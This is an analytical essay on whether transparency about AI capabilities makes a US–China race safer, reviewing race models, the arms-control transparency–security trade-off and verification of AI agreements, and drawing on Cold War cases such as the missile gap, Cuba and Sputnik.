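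The published condition for when publicity is riskier in a race without luck has a cube where there should be a square. The corrected condition is µ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η), and it applies only when µ is at least η + 1. For η = 0.9, every µ from 1.9 upwards satisfies it. A separate calculation for smaller µ shows that publicity becomes riskier at about µ = 1.44, almost exactly the value in the plot. As luck disappears at that value, the public and private risks both approach about 49.5%, so the plot shows a race in which extreme decisiveness makes publicity neither better nor worse. At µ = 2, the same calculation gives risks of 38% in public and 30% in private.

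Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as it becomes clearer how to build it. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. This suggests that publicity is safest at the start of a race and more dangerous near the end.

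They also illustrate the effects of information with the missile gap, Sputnik, South Africa's secret nuclear programme and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They chose each case to fit one combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, so the cases show that the mechanisms are plausible but don't test the model.

A further extension lets the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's. This assumption fits AI, since a second-place laboratory could also release something dangerous. It makes disaster more likely whatever the states know, partly because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn in a plain-language summary of the work against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

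### When rivals can see each other slow down

In the models so far, each side makes a single decision. Real competitors can also use information about each other to respond over many years. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger lasts as long as either firm is advancing. When the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

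In one model of a race between two firms, the race ends at a predictable point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, because each knows that its rival will notice and follow. If the news takes time, a firm that stops loses ground and the danger continues, because its rival keeps advancing. With a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop can also exist. The model may also apply to the United States and China, according to its authors.

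Faster detection can also backfire when trust is low. If each firm suspects that the other will keep racing no matter what, faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, since a reasonable rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

In the paper's numerical example, racing brings disaster after one year on average, and each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other firm, both firms stopping at once is still a possible equilibrium. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, even reasonable firms race until disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore remove the only safe outcome. With these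 numbers, though, this happens only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable between roughly 7% and 12%. At higher levels of trust, better monitoring doesn't have this effect.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research progresses at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. The firms can tacitly agree to keep pace with safety research, each understanding that if it breaks away, the other will race too. This is difficult because firms have more advanced models internally than they have released. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development and new models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices.

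The effect of a delay in seeing rivals' progress depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, no amount of transparency sustains the slower pace, because firms do better by racing. When it is high, firms hold back however long the delay. At intermediate risk, they keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

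This seems to contradict the 2013 result, in which close rivals did better not knowing they were close, but competitors can use the information differently in the two models. In a one-shot race, a competitor can only adjust its own caution, and it becomes less careful when it learns that a rival is close. A competitor in a continuing race can make its restraint depend on the rival's, which requires seeing what the rival is doing. The continuing race better describes two governments that expect to deal with each other for years, though it becomes less accurate if either believes that one final sprint will settle everything.

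### Effort and speed

These results do not directly show whether transparency speeds up the competition. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state has a fixed budget and chooses only how to divide it between safety and performance. If Beijing responded to an American disclosure by doubling its spending on both, AI might arrive much sooner and arms-race stability would decline, but the model cannot represent the extra spending.

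*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between getting to AGI first and making it safe. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases both speed and risk.

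Economists who study innovation contests look more directly at effort. In 1983, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole modelled patent races in which firms watch each other's progress. A firm that falls behind may give up if it sees no way to leapfrog the leader, but it keeps competing if it still has a chance. In 2019, Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir studied contests in which competitors also learn from each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from that work that a competitor may concede the prize when it discovers it is far behind, but that even a demonstration that something is possible can intensify the competition.

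A single announcement can both discourage and encourage a rival's effort. If an American model solves a problem no machine has solved before, Chinese developers learn that they are behind, which discourages effort, and that the problem is solvable, which encourages it. The encouragement should be strongest when a rival had doubted that the goal was achievable, and weaker when it was already convinced and only wanted to know who was ahead. The discouraging effect also depends on the rival being free to give up. A company can leave a market, but a government that thinks its security is at stake may feel that it has to continue.

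### What the models leave out

In these models, revealing a capability never changes it, but real disclosures sometimes reveal methods too. If the stronger team in the pair with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1 published enough about its work to raise its rival to 1.0, its lead would fall from 1.1 to 0.2. Without luck and at full enmity, the disaster risk would rise from zero to 80%. Publicity is safest in the models when the leader is far ahead, but such a leader also has the most to give away. Disclosing the leader's position without its methods would avoid this problem.

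The models also assume that public information is true. A leader has an incentive to exaggerate, because a rival that thinks it has no chance may stop competing. Soviet boasts about missiles in the 1950s had the opposite effect, however. A laggard may also want to look stronger, to deter an attack. In the model by Patell and Guest, a rival must decide whether to believe a signal. The race models leave out that decision, so their "public information" is closer to the result of perfect inspections than to a press release.

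The race models also leave out war. In these models, a state that learns it is hopelessly behind accepts defeat, which is why publicity can reduce the risk of an AI accident to zero. In Powell's commitment problem, the same discovery gives a state its strongest reason to attack while it still can. A wide, visible capability gap might therefore reduce the risk of an AI accident but increase the risk of a preventive attack.

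Treating each country as a single team is another simplification. When capabilities are public in the 2013 model, the leader's caution depends only on its nearest competitor. If the top two teams are both American companies, revealing how advanced China is would not change the leader's behaviour. With five teams, the risk is about 67% with or without secrecy. This is some reason to think that rivalry within the United States could matter more for safety than what Washington and Beijing know about each other. But the model assumes equal enmity between all teams, and an American company may fear a Chinese victory much more than a domestic one.

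The models also assume that every competitor knows what the prize is worth. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that a state unaware that superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage would not have that reason to race for it. A disclosure could therefore start a race by revealing the prize, even if it showed nothing alarming about who was ahead.

### Whether the American–Chinese race is close and decisive

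In the one-shot models, making capabilities public is most dangerous when hostile rivals are close and small leads reliably win. Whether the United States and China are close depends on what counts as capability. Published estimates mostly put the best Chinese AI models months behind the best American ones, but the estimates Tao cites put the United States far ahead in computing power. If the one-shot models are right, disclosing chip counts is therefore less likely to make developers cut corners than disclosing test scores, which would show a close race. Disclosing chip counts might also alarm China more, because it would show how far behind China could fall.

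The gap also affects the two sides differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The front-runner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. News that the gap is narrow could make both less willing to pause.

Decisiveness is harder to judge. *m* would be high if more chips reliably produced better models, because the side with more chips could then expect to win. But Barnett's wide range for the value of better techniques suggests much more uncertainty. Open weights and distillation also let the side that is behind catch up quickly, so being first may not decide the race. A lead could become much more decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly, since a small advantage might then grow too fast for anyone to copy.

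Estimates of how decisive AI will be have probably risen since 2023. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited a survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every job task by 2060, and warned that hype about rapid progress could make states take unnecessary risks. Many people now expect AGI much sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommended publicity for the early, uncertain stage of a race, so by their reasoning, these shorter timelines weaken the case for it.

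What leaders believe matters as much as the true value of *m*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is leading China and will continue to. They also note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. The slogan is about the size of the prize, which the models treat as part of enmity, rather than how reliably a small lead wins it. But a leader who believes the prize is everything will accept more risk for a small advantage.

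Developers' behaviour roughly indicates how decisive they think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues observed that top laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts for close rivals. They took this as a sign that progress was uncertain enough to keep laboratories cautious. The shrinking testing periods that Brundage described are evidence against that interpretation.

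## Why monitoring can threaten the state being monitored

Inspections reveal more than they are meant to, and the race models leave out the harm this can do to the inspected state. An official who visits a data centre to count chips also learns where the power enters the building and how many guards it has. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this transparency–security trade-off to explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race.

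### A floor and a ceiling for openness

In the model, two states bargain repeatedly over a disputed prize. One can secretly build up its arms, and the other can monitor it. In each round, the monitor either offers a division of the prize or takes a costly step such as imposing sanctions, attacking or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to invest in new weapons. The monitor may or may not notice the investment by the next round.

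Inspections help the monitoring state catch cheating. They can also improve its prospects in a war or an arms race, because inspectors come across targets and weaknesses, and some may be spies.

A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather exploit what its inspectors have learned than keep the deal. If any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also tempt the monitor to attack or arm, no deal is possible.

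Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 and a deal gives each state 50. A state that cheats gets 80 if it succeeds, but only 40 if the monitor catches it and the deal collapses. With a 75% chance of being caught, cheating brings 50 on average, the same as honesty, so the monitor needs at least that chance of catching it. If the monitor's spies would catch cheating only 25% of the time, the deal needs inspectors.

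Without inspectors, the monitor would get 40 by attacking. If this payoff rises by 1 for every 10 percentage points that inspectors add to the chance of detection, attacking brings 45 at 75% detection. That is less than 50, so the deal holds. But if the payoff rises by 5 for every 10 points, attacking is worth 50 at 45% detection, far below the floor. Changing the split doesn't help. Giving the monitor 60 would raise the ceiling to 65%, but the other state would then have only 40 and would cheat unless detection was certain.

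Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could keep increasing access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Fear of cheating therefore can't by itself explain why there is so little arms control. States must also have some reason to refuse the access that would remove that fear.

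A state may also refuse inspectors when it has no secret build-up to protect. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal the arming state stays closed to protect its chances in a conflict, even though its rival already assumes that it is arming. China's secrecy about its data centres is thus weak evidence that they contain something alarming. The appendix also shows that when both states can arm and monitor each other, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

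In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. They expect occasional false alarms to change little, but frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway. False alarms could matter for AI deals, since a large commercial training run may look much like a forbidden one.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

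Coe and Vaynman compared the model with arms negotiations in three periods. The first followed the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, they attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security agency that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him.

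In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq's secrecy made the United States more afraid, as Kreps would expect, but Saddam also had good reason to think openness was dangerous.

Between the two world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its construction without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers feared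 that if inspectors revealed this, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections that the Soviet Union rejected. American officials privately disliked the inspections too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about US warheads. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers and relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, and point out that satellites also determined what it covered, because they could detect silos but not count missiles in storage. (Their appendix dates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II.)

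The other pair of talks led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles that crews could move at night, out of sight of satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realise that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American factories working on stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections altogether.

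In the second round, the United States asked for access to a single production site and designed a sensor for its exit. The plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from outside. The sensor used radiation to check the size of a missile's second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could use it to determine whether a banned missile was leaving, but could learn very little about the permitted one. Soviet officials later complained that the device had collected images a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

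Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them. In a 1986 Politburo debate about inspecting Soviet forces in Europe, General Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would see how disorganised the divisions were. The political leaders overruled him, concluding that inspections would embarrass the army but not change the balance of power.

### How much the cases prove

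The documents are good evidence that the trade-off is real. Officials in very different countries and decades worried about what inspectors would learn, and some rejected inspections for that reason. The documents are weaker evidence that the trade-off decided the outcome.

Vaynman, who explained the missile freeze with Coe, later gave another explanation for it with Volpe. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the rockets changed between the two negotiations. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in underground silos and its space rockets stood on well-known launch pads, so analysts could easily tell them apart. The paper argues that better satellites had little to do with this change. Coe and Vaynman mention a third explanation in a footnote, which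 is that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it behind. Because all three possible causes changed between the two negotiations, comparing the negotiations cannot separate their effects.

The severity of a trade-off also depended on who was judging it. The INF inspections became less intrusive, but the Soviet leadership had also changed, and at one point Mikhail Gorbachev proposed stricter inspections than Washington would accept. Public positions can also be misleading. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for their own country, confident Moscow would refuse.

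Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders have to want an agreement before the details of monitoring can stop one, and he thinks today's great powers see too little harm in going without. It took the Cuban missile crisis to persuade the superpowers that they needed one. Each government also fears that if it seems eager, the other will demand concessions on other issues. If Weisiger is right, a perfect inspection device would not by itself bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement.

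Coe and Vaynman state that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries, based on a historical dataset of inflation-adjusted military spending. Most of that share presumably comes from the Cold War. The figure measures the size of those arms races, not how much spending the trade-off caused, since some of the money would have been spent under any treaty and some negotiations might have failed for other reasons.

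### What an inspector would see in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman describe secrets as "colocated" with a weapon when someone checking the weapon is likely to discover them too. The more secrets there are nearby, and the more access the check requires, the less open a state can safely be. For AI, the number of nearby secrets and the access required both depend on what the inspector wants to check.

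Chip counts reveal the least about how a developer works, because an inspector needs to see only the racks and perhaps the serial numbers. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that watching for large data centres by satellite creates no trade-off, because a rival learns nothing new from it. But a visitor inside the site could learn its vulnerabilities, including which chips it uses, how it cools them and which single failure would shut it down. Serial numbers might also help American investigators trace chips smuggled into China. If the same building serves the armed forces, even a simple count reveals something about military capacity.

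A chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing, so an inspector also needs **training records**, such as the code, the data and logs of the computing work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking that declared work is what the developer claims and checking that there is no undeclared work. The second task requires an account of everything a site has computed, which may include work for banks, hospitals or an intelligence agency. Records detailed enough to confirm a developer's account also contain information about its methods. A summary would reveal less, but the developer could falsify it more easily.

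Model weights are the most sensitive information to share with an inspector. An inspector with the weights could test the model directly, but could also copy them and search for weaknesses to use against anyone who relied on the model.

The two countries are therefore likely to differ in how much monitoring they would accept. A Chinese company that has published a model's weights loses nothing by showing them to an inspector, while OpenAI or Anthropic would risk its most valuable asset. China publishes much less about its data centres, so it would probably reveal more than the United States by opening them for a chip count. An exchange on identical terms could be easy for one country to accept and unacceptable to the other.

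The INF sensor suggests that states might accept more monitoring if a device revealed one fact and hid everything else. For AI, this might be a sealed computer that checks a developer's records and reports only whether they match what the developer declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several such methods, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that independent experts could check, whereas no comparable method can detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This objection is stronger for a model's behaviour than for the amount of computing behind it, because inspectors can physically measure chips and electricity.

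Governments could also keep secrets away from the sites being inspected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would have less to see. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly suggests keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI. This separation would be easiest to arrange before construction. However, a site used only to train the most advanced models is also a more obvious target.

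### Why AI may fall in a "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe developed the trade-off into a theory of which technologies states can control, based on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. When distinguishability is low, monitors need more access, which in Coe and Vaynman's model raises the minimum transparency an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, the same access exposes more secrets, which lowers the maximum transparency a state can safely accept.

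Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Their results fall into four groups:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970: the "dead zone" |

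A civilian nuclear plant can produce material for a bomb, so inspectors have to look inside it, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or ships. Inspecting satellites came to risk exposing more. In 1967, when satellites had few uses, the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and was also unwilling to accept inspections that might expose its secrets. Three sets of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

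Five cases fall in the dead zone, and only one of them produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall there too. The difference between a military AI system and a civilian one may exist only in its code, and AI is spreading through both the armed forces and the economy. In their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, would fail because its inspectors would need to see secrets.

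There are only five cases, and two of them, drones and cyber weapons, are so recent that governments have had little time to negotiate. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as stealth and electricity, and their later essay describes AI as this kind of enabling technology. They note that states have made no agreements to limit the excluded technologies, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. The verdict on AI is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from the theory, but it was not tested in the 29 cases.

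*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work but argues that projects to build superintelligence are different. They need the largest data centres, which makes them stand out from most civilian AI, and an unfinished system is not yet part of the economy or the armed forces. This argument is only partly convincing, because the size of a training run does not show whether it is military or commercial. Size will also become a weaker signal as developers get better at spreading training over many sites.

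A rule could avoid the problem by covering civilian and military projects alike. Coe and Vaynman give the example of the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell trucks from tanks. Such a ban would have been easy to monitor, but its economic cost would have been enormous. A limit on every training run above a certain size would also be easy to monitor but economically costly. Requiring only that such runs be reported would cost much less, and a government that wants to know how advanced its rival is may not need to know which runs are military.

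### Making military AI look different

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe proposed regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. An observer would then need to see only an action's effects, not the system behind it. They acknowledged that a state could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Such rules would do little for a government that fears a surprise attack it might not survive.

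In a later essay, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would deliberately make military AI easy to recognise. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in ways people can check. Vaynman and Volpe take encouragement from the Cold War, when officials made separate choices about missiles and space rockets, and the two came to look different. They think companies would join to keep their access to government customers. American chemical firms had a similar motive for taking part in the treaty banning chemical weapons, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

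A watermark identifies the systems that carry it, but a cheat would leave it off. To find an unmarked military system, inspectors would have to examine supposedly civilian ones, which is the intrusive search that the cartel is meant to avoid. Separate hardware would help, because a physical difference is harder to hide than a missing watermark, but it would also show an enemy which computers to attack. Even honest marking would leave each government uncertain about the rival's most advanced general-purpose models, which might move from civilian to military use within a month.

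Vaynman and Volpe argue that the cartel can work only if being first to AGI would not let a state eliminate its adversaries, and if a state that secretly blurred the line between military and civilian systems would not gain a large or lasting advantage. Governments that believed this would already have less reason to fear each other's progress. The rules must also not reveal company information that would weaken a participant or create new vulnerabilities, so participants would need to solve much of the transparency–security trade-off before the cartel began.

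## What the Cold War record shows

The arms talks Coe and Vaynman studied show what governments feared a rival might learn. Other Cold War episodes show how governments acted once they knew, or wrongly thought they knew, how far along a rival was.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States to give up the race and make concessions. In a Senate speech on August 14, 1958, John F. Kennedy warned that the most critical years of the missile "gap" would be 1960 to 1964.

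*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) reports that the Soviet Union had about a dozen ICBMs when the first ones entered service in the winter of 1959–60. Khrushchev's general staff had told him that destroying the United States would take 300, but he thought a dozen was enough because he believed President Eisenhower would consider even one nuclear explosion in an American city too many. In January 1960 he announced deep cuts to his armed forces. If Americans had been able to see his plans, they would have known he was trying to save money.

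American agencies had to guess at Soviet strength, and their guesses differed widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list each agency's 1960 forecasts. The joint estimate of September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, was much lower than those forecasts (the State Department's Office of the Historian has published part of it).

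| Who estimated Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | For 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Censors removed the September estimate's description of the new evidence, but Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, gives much of the credit to the first reconnaissance satellites, which had begun returning film in August 1960. Analysts studied the launch pads at Soviet test ranges, then looked for the same layout elsewhere. Forests hid the real sites from people on the ground, but satellites could photograph them from above. By September 1961 the analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible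 complexes, including two in places they had never suspected, and had ruled out many suspected sites.

The new evidence also made analysts more confident that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles. Most of these were within range of Europe, so the correction was much better news for Americans than for their allies.

Even the corrected figures were probably too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the 1961 totals as 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones. According to Bernstein in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States had about 177 ICBMs by October 1962 and believed the Soviet Union had about 75, but the true Soviet number was probably between 20 and 44.

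Collecting the evidence harmed diplomacy. Before the satellites, American U-2 spy planes supplied the clearest evidence against a missile gap. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot one down, and Khrushchev responded by wrecking a summit in Paris and threatening to build more missiles. Craig and Radchenko also write that Khrushchev knew the talk of a gap was nonsense and assumed American journalists wrote what their government thought, so he saw the false alarm in Washington as deliberate hostility.

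### Why the correction did not stop the build-up

The September estimate did not slow the American missile programme, which had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. This suggests that fear of a gap was not the only reason for building missiles.

One reason is that satellites could photograph launchers but couldn't show how many more Soviet leaders planned to build. American analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, looked at the same evidence and kept its estimate high.

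A lower Soviet count also mattered less than one might expect. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* argued that comparing totals was pointless for a country that did not intend to strike first, because it needed enough missiles to retaliate after a surprise attack. That number depends on the size of the enemy's force and on how well the country's own missiles are protected.

The Kennedy administration may also have stopped believing that the United States was behind in missiles before it expanded the missile programme. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap favoured the United States. In late March, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and twice the production capacity for the new Minuteman ICBM. Gilpatric was speaking decades later and may have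 remembered the conclusion as firmer than it was, since the CIA's notes show that the intelligence agencies were still reviewing their evidence in May.

The Manhattan Project followed a similar course. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Allied investigators discovered in late 1944 how little the Germans had achieved, but the project continued. In both cases, mistaken fear helped start or enlarge a programme, and accurate information came too late to stop it. Better information about a rival's AI is likewise most useful before governments commit their budgets.

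### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

Gilpatric made the American lead public in a speech on 21 October 1961. He spoke to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, according to the CIA's catalogue entry for *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1961). He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by attacking first. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow in the dispute over access to Berlin.

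Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but now he learned that the Americans knew too and that he could no longer bluff. He also had to assume that if they could count his unprotected launch pads, they could target them. American officials had already begun telling the Soviets this privately. In his account of the crisis, Laurence Chang mentions a meeting with the Soviet ambassador and possibly one between Kennedy and the Soviet foreign minister on 6 October. The speech therefore revealed less to Moscow than to everyone else, including Khrushchev's allies and his own generals.

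Seven months later, Khrushchev proposed putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. From there, the shorter-range missiles he had in large numbers could reach the United States. Historians disagree about whether the American disclosures helped cause this decision.

Garthoff (1988), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that many Soviet officials privately conceded that the main purpose of putting missiles in Cuba was to make up for the American lead in missiles. Zelikow (2018), in *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, notes that on 12 May 1962 Khrushchev was furious about an article in which the US administration had used a journalist to advertise its nuclear superiority and its readiness to escalate over Berlin. By Khrushchev's own account, he thought of the Cuban base the following week. Zelikow argues that he wanted the Americans to feel vulnerable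 enough to give way in Berlin. No known document shows Khrushchev linking the Cuban and Berlin plans, and Zelikow infers the link from the fact that both were due to culminate in November 1962.

Bernstein considers the evidence for the Berlin motive weak. He thinks that, besides narrowing the gap in missiles, Khrushchev may have wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to answer the American missiles in Turkey. Craig and Radchenko put more weight on prestige. They point out that Khrushchev had raised the idea of missiles in Cuba in a letter to Kennedy in April 1961, six months before Gilpatric spoke.

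The letter shows that Gilpatric did not give Khrushchev the idea. The timing in May 1962 makes it plausible that American publicity helped turn an old idea into a plan. But the missiles Gilpatric described were real and growing in number, and they would have worried Khrushchev even without the speech. The speech was also a threat, not just a disclosure. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue in *We All Lost the Cold War* that American threats did more to provoke than to restrain the Soviet Union in 1962. The same figures, given privately and without the warning about Berlin, might have had a different effect.

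After the crisis, the Soviet Union set out to catch up, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that estimates in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. Although satellites had largely solved the problem of counting existing launchers, the forecasts were still badly wrong, this time too low instead of too high.

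### Sputnik

Khrushchev's missile boasts were false, but the Soviet Union did launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and anyone with a suitable radio could confirm it.

Sputnik surprised the public far more than the experts, and the American government had plenty of warning. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites, and American intelligence had judged in early 1957 that the Soviet Union could do so that year. Moscow had also announced a successful ICBM test in August. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States still underestimated Soviet progress and that Eisenhower had not made speed a priority.

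The US government then quickly set up new agencies and increased funding for science and education. In February 1958, the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency. Congress passed a law that year to fund the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages, and NASA opened in October. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959.

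Most of the technology, however, was already in development. The United States launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, which was far too little time to design one from scratch. A rocket from the navy's Vanguard project, which Eisenhower pushed forward after Sputnik, failed on the launch pad in December 1957. The army succeeded first, with a rocket similar to one it had flown in 1956. NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees. Morgan notes that Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris missile were also in development before Sputnik and received more resources afterwards.

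Sputnik is therefore good evidence that a rival's public success can increase budgets and change priorities, but weaker evidence that such a success can start a programme. The launch also revealed almost nothing about how to build the rocket, so the Americans did not catch up by copying. The United States decided to go to the Moon only in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person in space.

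Sputnik helped transparency in one respect, because it passed over many countries without objection and made it easier for the United States to argue later that its reconnaissance satellites could do the same.

### Routine notification

Gilpatric's speech and Sputnik were dramatic, one-sided disclosures. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a far more routine kind. Each promised to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. Dedicated centres in Washington and Moscow relayed the notices.

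The agreement was meant to prevent either side from mistaking a test for an attack. Bernstein mentions an American ICBM test from California during the Cuban missile crisis that Soviet agents might have misread this way. A launch notice reveals little, because the other side's warning systems would usually detect the launch anyway. It doesn't reveal how accurate the missile is or how many more the launching country has.

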